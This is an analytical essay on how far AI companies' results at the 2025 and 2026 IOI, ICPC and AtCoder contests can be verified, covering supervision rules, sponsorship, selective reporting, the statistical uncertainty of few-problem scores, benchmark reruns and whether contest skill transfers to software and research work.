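Observation by an organiser would be the best evidence of whether the systems had human help or internet access, but it is mostly missing. OpenAI's ICPC entry may be an exception because the company had a team in Baku, but it isn't clear what the ICPC's staff watched.

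### Why a judge can't rule out human help

A judge receives a program and the time it arrived. It has no information about who or what wrote the program.

Suggesting an algorithm takes skill, but a person can also help in a few seconds by restarting a run that has gone off course or choosing between two candidate programs. NVIDIA's comparison of selection methods showed that choosing well makes a large difference, and a strong competitive programmer picking by hand might have matched the best of those methods.

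To confirm that nobody helped an AI system, someone has to watch both the company's team and the computers running the system for the whole contest. Staff at the venue can watch the team and its laptops, but if those laptops connect to a data centre in another country, the staff can't see who is working there. The only complete solution is to bring the computers running the system into the hall and cut them off from the outside, which is what the IOI's technical committee wanted.

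### How the IOI came to accept online entries

In March 2025, four months before the contest, the IOI's president told its International Committee, which runs the olympiad between the national delegations' yearly meetings, about an idea to invite AI companies to "battle" for a fee. The IOI's *Minutes of the 24-28 March 2025 Meetings* (2025) record the technical committee's view that only one setup would be fair. The companies would bring their own hardware to the contest site and have no outside communication. Their machines would connect only to the contest network and submit programs directly. The scientific committee, which is responsible for the problems, said it was considering no other option.

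By late July, the plan had changed. According to the IOI's minutes from Sucre, the president reported that some companies had received invitations independently of the International Committee. The idea of inviting them came from sponsorship talks involving the president, the treasurer and a member of the technical committee. One company would compete onsite and others online. Less than a week before the first contest day, nobody had signed an agreement, and a protocol existed only for the onsite company.

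It isn't clear why the organisers accepted online entries after this advice, but the amount of power such systems can need may have been one reason. Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 chips at once for NVIDIA's IOI run in 2026, enough to fill more than ten of the company's standard 72-chip server racks. The hall in Sucre could not have powered anything like that. On the first contest day it lost mains power for 20 minutes, the diesel generator failed, and the contest servers ran on batteries that would have lasted half an hour.

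A rule that companies must bring their own hardware would also limit their computing power. The technical committee asked for the rule to make the contest fair and secure, but it would also have brought the contest closer to a comparison on equal resources. It would have excluded the largest systems, which the companies most want to show.

### The rules for AI companies

The committee agreed on rules for what the companies could publish. The main difference was in what they could say about human help:

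| | Onsite entry | Online entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | IOI staff, including for internet access | nobody; the IOI relies on the "honour system" |
| Statement about human help | may say that IOI staff verified "no meaningful human interaction" | must say that nobody verified or supervised this |
| Statement about limits | same time and submission limits as the students | same time and submission limits as the students |

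Both kinds of entrant needed the IOI's approval before publishing, and the IOI was not to withhold it unreasonably. The one-week wait was meant to keep attention on the students, and one committee member had hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines". The wait also left time to agree on exact wording.

Somebody has to start the system, and somebody may have to restart a machine that crashes. The rules didn't define when such help becomes "meaningful". The committee asked all the companies to share every human interaction in as much detail as possible, so that it could design better protocols later, but the rules did not make publication depend on this.

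Every online entrant had to publish the same disclaimer whether or not anyone had helped, so the disclaimer isn't a sign of wrongdoing. A company could avoid it only by competing onsite.

### The delegates' objections

Most national delegations learned the details the day before the first contest day, at a meeting of the IOI's General Assembly, in which every delegation has a vote. According to the minutes, the president opened the topic by apologising for the lack of communication.

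Mexico's delegates then asked how much the AI companies were paying, and the official answering questions could not tell them. When Canada asked again, a committee member said it felt like too little, and others said they could not reveal exact figures. The treasurer had told the International Committee that the amounts were substantial and were part of private sponsorship agreements.

Luxembourg was mainly concerned about transparency. New Zealand wanted the assembly to discuss the matter properly and vote on it. Australia worried about publicity because some companies had made claims about other competitions on social media, and it asked the committee to enforce its rules strictly. The International Mathematical Olympiad had faced a backlash over AI companies that same month, and an IOI committee member had already cited it as a warning.

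In a straw poll, a solid majority of delegates said they were "mostly okay" with the AI contest going ahead the next day. They had agreed beforehand that a vote in favour would not mean they were happy with the details or supported AI contests in future years. The lack of transparency was later one of the complaints behind a motion to remove the president, though most of that debate was about other matters. The motion failed, with 39 votes for and 34 against, short of the two thirds it needed.

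Later that week, the delegates discussed in smaller groups whether to hold AI contests. They voted 32 to 1 in favour, with a very strong push to allow onsite entry only. This is consistent with their earlier anger, which was mostly about short notice and secrecy. But the poll was informal and only 33 people voted, whereas 76 votes and abstentions were recorded on the president's removal. It therefore reflects the views of those who took part rather than a decision by the whole assembly.

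The scientific committee reached a similar view and recommended after the contest that the IOI officially accept only onsite AI results in future. It wanted to disturb the students' contest as little as possible and to prevent cheating, such as uncontrolled human help or leaked problems. OpenAI's 2025 score would not qualify under that standard, but the committee did not accuse any 2025 entrant of wrongdoing.

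### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published its IOI result on 11 August, two days after the waiting period ended. It reported that its system had the same time and submission limits as the students, which matches half of the wording the IOI required.

It isn't clear whether the announcement also included the other half, the statement that nobody had verified or supervised human interaction. This half matters more because a reader who learns that a system entered the IOI's AI contest under the students' limits could easily assume that the IOI had checked everything else too. If the disclaimer was missing, the IOI would be partly responsible, since it had to approve the result before publication.

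OpenAI also said that its system had no internet access. The wording for online entrants doesn't cover this, and the IOI had no way to check it, so the claim rests on OpenAI's word. The organisers could, however, support OpenAI's statement about limits from their own records, because the contest software logs every submission.

Ficek and colleagues state clearly in a footnote that NVIDIA's 2026 run was unofficial and unsupervised. The abstract leaves this out and mentions only that the system had the same time, internet and submission constraints as the students.

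### AI at the 2026 IOI

Onsite entry was still undecided in February 2026. According to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, the president wanted to hold an AI contest that summer in a "more proper and formal way" than in 2025. The scientific committee asked for clear requirements. When the president said the intention was to go ahead, the secretary pointed out that the International Committee had not agreed to this.

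The committee was cautious but open to the idea. It set up a working group, and one member stressed that it needed a clear plan by June. The treasurer would deal with the sponsors and any extra costs charged to the AI entrants.

It is not clear whether the IOI then held an official AI contest in August. In July, The Decoder expected OpenAI to target the 2026 IOI next. Ficek and colleagues report that NVIDIA's system used the same submission platform as the students, so the IOI must have given the team access. They also thank the IOI for its time and support.

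In practice, this was close to the online category of 2025. The contest's judge scored the programs, but nobody from the IOI watched how the system produced them. The delegates had pushed for onsite entry, yet this was another unsupervised result, although this time the team itself called it unofficial.

### Two kinds of entry at the ICPC

According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its system received the ICPC problems in the same PDF as the students and had five hours to solve them. The company also says an official ICPC judge evaluated the system's programs in parallel with those of the university teams.

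The ICPC's final scoreboard ranks only university teams, so it doesn't confirm either AI score. The ICPC has a separate page titled *OpenAI at the 2025 ICPC World Finals*, which Ficek and colleagues cite for OpenAI's result. They cite DeepMind's own announcement for Gemini's.

OpenAI's claims about how its system worked came from its own researchers. Willison (2025) quotes Rohaninejad as saying that the system itself chose which answers to submit and that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. It was unclear at first whether the models could run code or use the internet. Ten days after the announcement, Willison added El-Kishky's confirmation that they could run code but had no internet access.

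"No internet" presumably means that the models could not look anything up. The team in Baku would still have needed a network connection to reach them, since they almost certainly ran in a data centre. An observer standing next to the team would have found it hard to check that the models used no outside information, so OpenAI's kind of onsite entry is weaker evidence than an entry run on the isolated hardware that the IOI's technical committee had in mind.

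Gemini competed remotely and, according to Lin and Cheng, followed ICPC rules "under the guidance of the competition organizers". The ICPC reviewed the solutions and confirmed the score, but Lin and Cheng note that its review did not extend to "our system, processes, or underlying model".

DeepMind also published Gemini's programs, so outsiders can read them, run them on inputs of their own and check whether the one for Problem C uses priorities and nested searches. The published code is good evidence that the solutions exist and work as described, but it can't show whether a person helped write them.

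Lin and Cheng don't explicitly say that Gemini had no internet access or human help. Following ICPC rules might imply that it had neither, but those rules are written for three students sharing one computer, and someone has to decide how they apply to a model running elsewhere.

Google DeepMind doesn't claim that Gemini had no training for the contest. It describes training Gemini on some of the hardest problems coders have faced, refers to an "advanced Gemini Deep Think for ICPC", and thanks six competitive programming experts for their insights. None of this broke any rule. News reports tend to put the OpenAI and Gemini results side by side, so readers may assume that both companies made the same claims about training.

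### What spectators could see at AtCoder

AtCoder's scores are the easiest to check because AtCoder normally lets anyone read contestants' programs after a contest. With a program and the seeds AtCoder promised to release after the 2025 final, anyone can generate the same grids, run the program on them and count the commands. Small differences in processor speed might change the result slightly, but a false score would be easy to spot.

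A contestant's earlier submissions also show how a program developed, and whether it improved in small steps or switched suddenly to a new approach. But the code would look the same whether the switch came from the model or from a person.

In 2026, the live broadcast let spectators follow the ranking during the contest and see the system fail at problems D and E before solving them. A company that competes in public can't run its system five times and report only the best attempt, or keep quiet about a bad result. OpenAI took the risk of a public loss in 2025, when Dębiak beat its system.

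Online entrants at the IOI ran less of a risk because the rules controlled how they could publish their results but did not require them to publish. If companies publish mainly their good results, the public record makes AI systems in general look better than they were, though this does not affect the accuracy of OpenAI's own score.

A broadcast shows little about how a system works, so spectators relied on Minaiev, an OpenAI employee, for information about the 2026 system's scaffold and lack of internet access.

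### OpenAI as a sponsor

OpenAI was a sponsor of AtCoder's 2025 final and, according to The Decoder, also sponsored the 2026 finals. The IOI's president named OpenAI as one of three new sponsors in 2025, along with the trading firm Hudson River Trading and DianMao.

The IOI lost a major sponsor after the 2024 contest, and its president later told the committee that without global sponsors there might have been no IOI in 2025. In February 2026, the treasurer put central sponsorship at roughly €300,000, about eleven times the €27,500 of regular income in the organisation's 2026 budget. OpenAI's share of the sponsorship is not public.

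OpenAI's sponsorship gives little reason to doubt the scores. Software calculated them using tests the organisers had prepared for the human contestants, so favouring OpenAI would have meant tampering with the judge or leaking the problems, and there is no sign of either. At AtCoder, the sponsor's system lost in 2025. In 2026, AtCoder offered its human finalists a bonus for beating the sponsor's system and reportedly chose a problem to suit them.

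Sponsorship is a better reason to ask about the conditions of entry, because an organiser that depends on a company's money may accept weaker supervision or be slow to object to a misleading announcement. The IOI's technical and scientific committees wanted isolated hardware onsite, but after sponsorship talks the contest accepted online entries. The technical committee member who had joined those talks also became the contact for approving the companies' results. However, one person often has several jobs in an organisation run largely by volunteers, and nothing in the minutes shows that money bought a concession. The IOI also set fairly strict publication rules, which would have been less likely if it were trying to please its sponsors.

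Publishing the payments and the conditions attached to them would settle much of this. Several delegations asked for roughly that in Sucre.

### Unverified claims can still be believable

Nobody independent has checked most of the claims in the lower half of the table, but there are good reasons to believe the main ones.

Having people write the programs would have been risky for either company. Getting caught would have damaged its reputation far more than a silver-level score would, and it would have had to rely on everyone involved to keep quiet. Lin and Cheng name well over a hundred contributors to Gemini's entry. Those who ran the system would know what happened during the five hours, though most of the others would not.

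Organisers also publicly endorsed the results. Bill Poucher, the ICPC's executive director, congratulated DeepMind and said that Gemini had achieved "gold-level results". This carries some weight because a false result would embarrass the ICPC. However, the ICPC did not review how Gemini worked, so its endorsement isn't independent evidence about that, and the contest also benefits from the publicity.

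The results do not look like those of a system that had expert help. OpenAI's IOI system missed an improvement on Migrations that a silver medallist found, although OpenAI employs former champions who could probably have found it. Gemini solved no more problems in its last two hours at the ICPC, although the two it missed appear to include one that eight university teams solved. A company willing to cheat would probably have started with these problems. This is evidence only against substantial help, and it does not rule out a quick restart or a choice between two programs.

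The claim about training is harder to assess because it is vague. OpenAI's statement that it "did not train any model specifically for the ICPC" is probably true, but it could describe a model that has seen few contest problems or one that has practised on thousands. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems for NVIDIA's models, drawn from 16 families of competitions and from programming websites, and they call the result a specialised system. A company could train a general-purpose model on the same collection, along with much other data, and truthfully say that it had not trained the model for any particular contest.

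NVIDIA plans to release the model from its 2026 run and the code to run and evaluate it. Outsiders with enough chips could then test whether the model can reach such a score without help. They would still have to trust the team about the training data, because third-party rights prevent NVIDIA from releasing all of it.

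## What one contest result says about ability

Even if every claim about the 2025 entries is true, each result comes from a single contest with few problems. The ICPC scores are based on twelve problems, OpenAI's IOI score on six and its AtCoder result on one. A system can happen to get problems that suit it, and companies can choose which results to announce.

### Twelve problems as a sample

If the twelve ICPC problems were a random sample from a huge pool of similar problems, a system that could solve 90% of the pool would solve all twelve in 28% of contests. A system that could solve 74% would still do so in almost 3%.

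A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. It leaves out rates so low that a result this good would come up less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that a result this bad would. For twelve out of twelve, the lower end is the rate *p* at which *p*¹² = 0.025, which is about 74%. Here are the intervals for OpenAI, Gemini and two of the gold-medal teams:

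| Entry | Solved | True success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 of 12 | 62% to nearly 100% |
| Gemini | 10 of 12 | 52% to 98% |
| Tsinghua University | 9 of 12 | 43% to 95% |

Any rate between 74% and 95% fits all four results, so on this model the four entries could have been equally able.

Comparing two entries on the same problems is a bit more informative, because problems that both solved can be ignored. OpenAI's system solved every problem that Gemini solved and two more. If the systems were equally good, each of those two problems would have been equally likely to go to either system, and both would go to the same one half the time. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only if six such problems all went to the same system, which would happen about 3% of the time if the systems were equally good. OpenAI's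 system did better in this contest, but two problems are too few to rank the systems in general.

The IOI's partial credit gives more detail about each problem, but the contest has only six problems. OpenAI's system averaged 89% of the points, and a standard calculation from the spread of its six scores gives an interval from about 73% to the maximum. The interval is rough because three of the six scores were already at the maximum.

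Medal labels can make small differences in score look large. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI problems, which is 0.98 points above the gold cut-off.

### Contest problems are not a random sample

The calculation above assumes that every problem is equally hard, but organisers deliberately mix easy and hard ones. Suppose a system is certain to solve ten of the twelve problems and has an even chance on each of the other two. It would solve eleven on average and never fewer than ten. If it instead had an 11 in 12 chance on every problem, it would solve fewer than ten about 7% of the time. Assuming equal difficulty therefore exaggerates how much a score would change if the system tried the same problems again.

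It can also understate how much a score would change in another contest, where all the problems might be harder. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on informatics olympiad problems. GPT-5 fully solved 92% of the easy problems, 60% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones. At those rates, it would solve about nine of the 12 problems in a contest with eight easy, two medium and two hard ones, but only about six if two were easy, two medium and eight hard.

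A system's result also depends on the types of problem in the contest. GPT-5 solved 71% of the problems tagged as mathematics but only 38% of those about trees, which are networks without loops. An organiser could therefore lower its score by setting more tree problems, without making the contest harder for people.

The intervals are most useful for showing how little twelve problems can tell us about a system's ability. They don't give the probability that OpenAI's system would do as well at the next World Finals.

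### One problem with 2,000 grids

AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final measured each program's performance very precisely by testing it on 2,000 grids. But all the grids came from one problem, about robots and walls.

Suppose one contestant's lead over another typically varies by 15 percentage points from problem to problem and by 20 points from grid to grid. These are invented numbers. The uncertainty about the average lead is then

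√(15² / problems + 20² / total grids).

| Contest | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 problem, 50 grids | 15.3 points |
| 1 problem, 2,000 grids | 15.0 points |
| 10 problems, 50 grids each | 4.8 points |

Going from 50 grids to 2,000 barely improves the estimate of ability, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having a single problem. Ten problems with a quarter as many grids in total would be much more informative. Dębiak's 9.5% lead is therefore a reliable measure of how the two programs compare on this problem, but it is weak evidence about who would win on another.

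Repeating a benchmark many times also can't show how a model would do on different problems. Ficek and colleagues averaged their one-program scores on the 2025 contests over 1,000 runs, which removes nearly all the luck in how a model answers those particular problems.

### Announcing only the successes

Companies also decide which contests to enter. In 2025, OpenAI placed second at AtCoder, sixth at the IOI and first at the ICPC. It didn't enter AtCoder's algorithm division that year, and according to Understanding AI, its models weren't good enough to compete there. A reader who sees only the three results would probably overestimate how broad the systems' abilities were.

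Keeping quiet about bad results has a stronger effect. Imagine a strong system and a weak one that each enter five contests, and companies that announce only gold-level scores:

| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of gold in each contest | 90% | 30% |
| Average number of golds in five contests | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one gold | over 99.9% | 83% |
| Golds as a share of announced results | 100% | 100% |

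If a company names one contest in advance and then wins gold, the strong system is three times as likely as the weak one to have produced that result. If a reader knows only that the company won gold somewhere, the ratio is 1.2 to 1, because the weak system usually wins gold somewhere too.

When several companies enter one contest and only the best announces its score, that score can make AI systems in general look more capable than they are. The other AI entrants' scores at the 2025 IOI do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's score was typical of AI systems that summer.

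Selective reporting can't fully explain the results, however. A system that solves half of such problems would solve all twelve in one contest out of 4,096 on average, so unreported failures can't plausibly explain OpenAI's perfect ICPC score. The 2025 results are good evidence that very capable systems existed, but weaker evidence of how consistently those systems performed.

A company could also test many versions of a system and report only the best result. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite research on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where some providers tested up to 27 private versions of a model before making one public. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. A single entry in a live contest avoids this bias.

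### What advance registration would fix

A company could register its entry publicly before a contest. The registration would name the contest, the version of the system, its computing budget and the score that counts, and commit the company to publishing the result. If the company then hid a failure, the public would see a registration without a result. The company also couldn't switch to a more flattering score afterwards.

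AtCoder's 2025 final came fairly close to this. AtCoder announced OpenAI's participation the day before and published the standings, so a bad result would have been public. But OpenAI didn't say which model it was entering.

Registration would make it easier to see when companies choose contests that suit their systems, but it wouldn't stop them from doing so. It also wouldn't add problems to a contest or show whether a person helped.

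Cruz and Aji propose a stricter approach, a separate olympiad for language models. Organisers would keep even the types of task secret, and companies would have to freeze their systems before anyone outside the organising committee saw the tasks. The organisers would then run every entry on the same harness and release the tasks and code afterwards. Models on their own and models with tools would compete in separate tracks.

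The 2025 contests already had secret problems but lacked a public commitment to a frozen system and a common harness, which the proposal would add. A common harness would leave out a system's own scaffold, though, which can provide much of its strength in contests. Cruz and Aji's track for systems would allow scaffolds within set budgets, but would probably still exclude entries as large as NVIDIA's 760-chip run. Scores from a single olympiad with a few dozen tasks would also still have wide uncertainty intervals.

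### Reruns of the IOI

Outsiders can avoid some of these limits by testing many public models on old problems. *IOI* (2026), by the language model evaluation company Vals AI, covers 18 problems from three years of the olympiad, including 2026.

Each model runs in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, without internet access. It gets the materials a contestant would have, such as the problem statement and the sample grader, and can write and test programs freely. The official tests then score the one program it leaves in its workspace. Unlike a contestant, the model can't resubmit or see its score while working, so in this respect the benchmark is harder than the contest.

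The board of 29 October 2026 lists 46 models:

| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $5.31 |
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | $6.50 |
| 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | $1.26 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | $4.35 |
| 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | $7.98 |
| 23 | GPT 5.3 Codex | 53.83% | $2.68 |
| 46 | Mercury 2.5 | 2.44% | $0.16 |

The scores all match whole-number totals out of 1,800 points, so each model probably had one attempt per problem. Small gaps are therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability. GPT-6.1 Sol leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 33 points, a third of the value of one problem. Even a perfect score on 18 problems is consistent with a true success rate as low as 81%.

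Many of the models did worst on the 2026 problems, which Vals AI uses to check for memorisation because they came out after the models were trained. The lower scores could mean that the models had memorised older problems, but people found the 2026 problems hard too, since the human gold cut-off fell from 438 points in 2025 to 361. Memorisation can't explain the two perfect scores, which include the 2026 problems.

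*LiveOIBench* is much larger, with 403 problems from 72 contests held by 14 olympiads between 2023 and 2025. It includes the IOI from 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Zou and colleagues had each of 34 models write eight programs per problem and counted only the best one.

GPT-5, run at medium reasoning effort, came top. It fully solved 63% of the 403 problems, with a 95% interval of about five percentage points either way. It beat 82% of the human contestants on average and reached gold level in exactly half of the 72 contests. A company that entered this version of GPT-5 in one of those contests, chosen at random, would have had an even chance of announcing a gold.

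More reasoning would probably have raised the score. When Zou and colleagues switched gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's downloadable model, from medium to high effort, its share of golds rose from 29% to 50%. GPT-5 was still the best model in the ICML 2026 version of *LiveOIBench*, but newer models are far stronger, as the Vals AI board shows.

Zou and colleagues also checked for memorisation. Models did no worse on problems published after their training data ended, and GPT-5's correct programs had little in common with the official solutions. The comparison by publication date is more useful because it would also detect a model that remembered the idea behind a solution and wrote new code for it.

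### Reruns of the ICPC problems

Before the 2025 World Finals, public models were far from gold level on ICPC problems. *ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) collected 118 problems from 11 recent ICPC contests, including regional ones. The best of 15 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 28.8% of them within five attempts per problem. That was about three problems per contest, compared with 7.5 for human gold medallists.

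On the 2025 World Finals problems, the best public evidence comes from Ficek and colleagues. They measured how often a single program from various downloadable models was right:

| Model | Programs that were right | Average problems solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 16.9% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.8% | 5.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 65.7% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.6% | 8.4 |

The result for gpt-oss-120b is especially useful because OpenAI released that model in August 2025, before the contest, so its training data can't have included the problems. With one program per problem, it would have solved about as many as the median human team, which solved six. A stronger model with many more attempts could therefore plausibly solve ten or twelve.

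Evidence on the public version of GPT-5 is much thinner. In a Hacker News discussion of the results, one user gave it Problem A, which 45 university teams had solved. After nearly eight minutes, it returned a placeholder instead of a solution. Other users asked why the tester hadn't used one of GPT-5's stronger reasoning modes, and one suspected a bug. Another user submitted a different group's AI-written program for Problem B, and the judge rejected it.

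We can learn very little from one failed attempt at one problem, particularly since OpenAI's ICPC system also had an experimental model that wrote programs and chose which ones to submit. But the failure does suggest that an ordinary user couldn't expect to match the contest result with a single prompt.

Google DeepMind also tested a similar version of Gemini on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals. Lin and Cheng report that it reached gold level on both and performed as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers. Two more gold-level results would make luck a less likely explanation for the 2025 score. But solutions to those problems were already online, and Lin and Cheng don't say how many problems the system solved or how they compared it with the top 20. DeepMind also had no obligation to mention tests that went badly.

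### Why a later success can't confirm a 2025 claim

Reruns with newer models make the 2025 results more plausible because they show that language models can solve problems this hard. If the best models of 2026 still failed at most IOI problems, OpenAI's 2025 score would look suspicious. But GPT-6 Astra's 100% on the Vals AI benchmark doesn't confirm that score, because Astra would get the same result even if OpenAI had exaggerated. A newer model's success shows what became possible later, possibly with the help of published solutions.

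Scaffolds make comparisons harder still. Six weeks after OpenAI announced that its system had earned 89% of the points at the IOI, Vals AI (2025) scored GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming agents, at 9.8% on an earlier version of its IOI benchmark. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI had used an ensemble with an unreleased model and up to 50 submissions per problem. Vals AI used the same prompts for every model.

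In a more recent example, Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, scored 48.94% on the 2026 Vals AI board, but *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that it got full marks on the 2026 IOI problems. Most of the difference is probably due to the paper's scaffold, which has the model solve a problem, review the solution and verify it over several sessions. Some may come from the problems, since the Vals AI score also covers two other years.

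The score also depends on the model. Samadi and colleagues generated up to 5,000 programs per subtask with each of four downloadable models, and only gpt-oss-120b's programs were good enough for a gold-level score at the 2025 IOI.

Some reruns test a model under tighter limits than contestants faced. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with human contestants on three IOI tasks and found that the model had an advantage on only one. The model had a single attempt at medium effort, while the students had competed under the normal contest rules. The paper states that this isn't a head-to-head comparison.

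Confirming a 2025 claim requires the same model and scaffold, and problems the model hadn't seen. This may still be partly possible for the ICPC. GPT-5 wrote eleven of OpenAI's twelve accepted programs, and Zou and colleagues give late September 2024 as the end of its training data, almost a year before the contest. An outsider with access to the original GPT-5 could have it write a few hundred programs for each problem and count how many are correct. That would test the claim about GPT-5, but not the experimental model that chose which programs to submit.

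### Does contest skill carry over to software work?

Lin and Cheng argue that the ICPC requires the same skills as many scientific and engineering fields: understanding a complex problem, planning a multi-step solution and carrying it out without mistakes. They give drug and microchip design as examples.

There is some evidence that skills used in programming contests go along with broader programming ability. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) tests how well models reason about data structures, the ways programs organise data, which are central to algorithm contests. Models that do well on this test also tend to do well on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems, and on SWE-bench, where they fix reported problems in real software projects.

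A commenter in the Hacker News thread described seeing a researcher from another field present a complicated program full of rules of thumb. The commenter thought a standard computer graphics algorithm could have solved the problem directly. A model that recognises such cases could help many people who have never heard of the algorithm they need.

But contests leave out parts of software work. A contest problem comes with a complete specification, and the program is usually at most a few pages long and never needs maintenance. A professional programmer often has to find out what the customer wants, change a large system that other people wrote, and avoid breaking features that nobody mentioned.

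Benchmarks of software work often rank models differently from benchmarks of contest problems. *LoCoBench* (2025) tests software tasks that require reading large amounts of code. In C++, GPT-5 scored 0.535 on it and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.523. On the olympiad problems in *LiveOIBench*, also in C++, GPT-5 fully solved 63% and GPT-4.1 only 18%. The gap on LoCoBench may be smaller partly because of how it calculates its scores, which are close together for all the models. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was well behind GPT-5 on olympiad problems, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on LoCoBench.

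The pattern is similar for newer models. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* puts GPT-6 Astra first on a set of complex engineering tasks in a computer terminal, but with a score of only 47.6%. This is the model that got 100% on the Vals AI benchmark. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Snorkel AI looks for tasks that current models can't do, so low scores are expected. The order of the models is more informative, and it gives mixed evidence:

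| Model | IOI problems (Vals AI) | Software tasks (Snorkel AI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 47.6% on Agentic Coding 2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | 42.8% on Agentic Coding 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | 34.6% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.33% | 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 |

The first two models are in the same order on both benchmarks, while the last two swap places.

Everyday programming isn't a single skill either. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages and compared their rankings on different kinds of task. Rankings for using software libraries correctly and for understanding what a piece of code is for had a correlation of only 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A contest score is therefore unlikely to predict how well a model does on all everyday programming tasks.

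Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that contest skill itself carries over to software work. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so scores on almost any two benchmarks rise together. A better test would be to train a model on contest problems and measure its software work before and after. Ficek and colleagues did the first half of this with the small Nemotron-3-Nano model, raising its score from 16.9% to 51.0% on the ICPC problems and from 17.6% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro. But LiveCodeBench Pro also consists of contest problems, so the gain shows only that practice for some contests helps with others.

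### Does it carry over to research?

Whether contest ability carries over to research probably depends on how quickly a computer can check an idea. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* also applied its olympiad workflow to mathematics. The workflow solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems that require computer-checked proofs. On Lean-Eval, another test of formal proof, it solved 251 of 304 problems, compared with 112 in the official GPT-5.6 result. Systems that generate, check and revise their answers can therefore do well outside programming contests, as long as checking is quick.

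Lin and Cheng's two examples differ in how quickly candidates can be tested. A microchip designer can test many layouts in simulation, much as a heuristic contestant tests programs on practice grids. A drug may take years of laboratory work and clinical trials to test, so a system that relies on trying thousands of candidates would get far less feedback.
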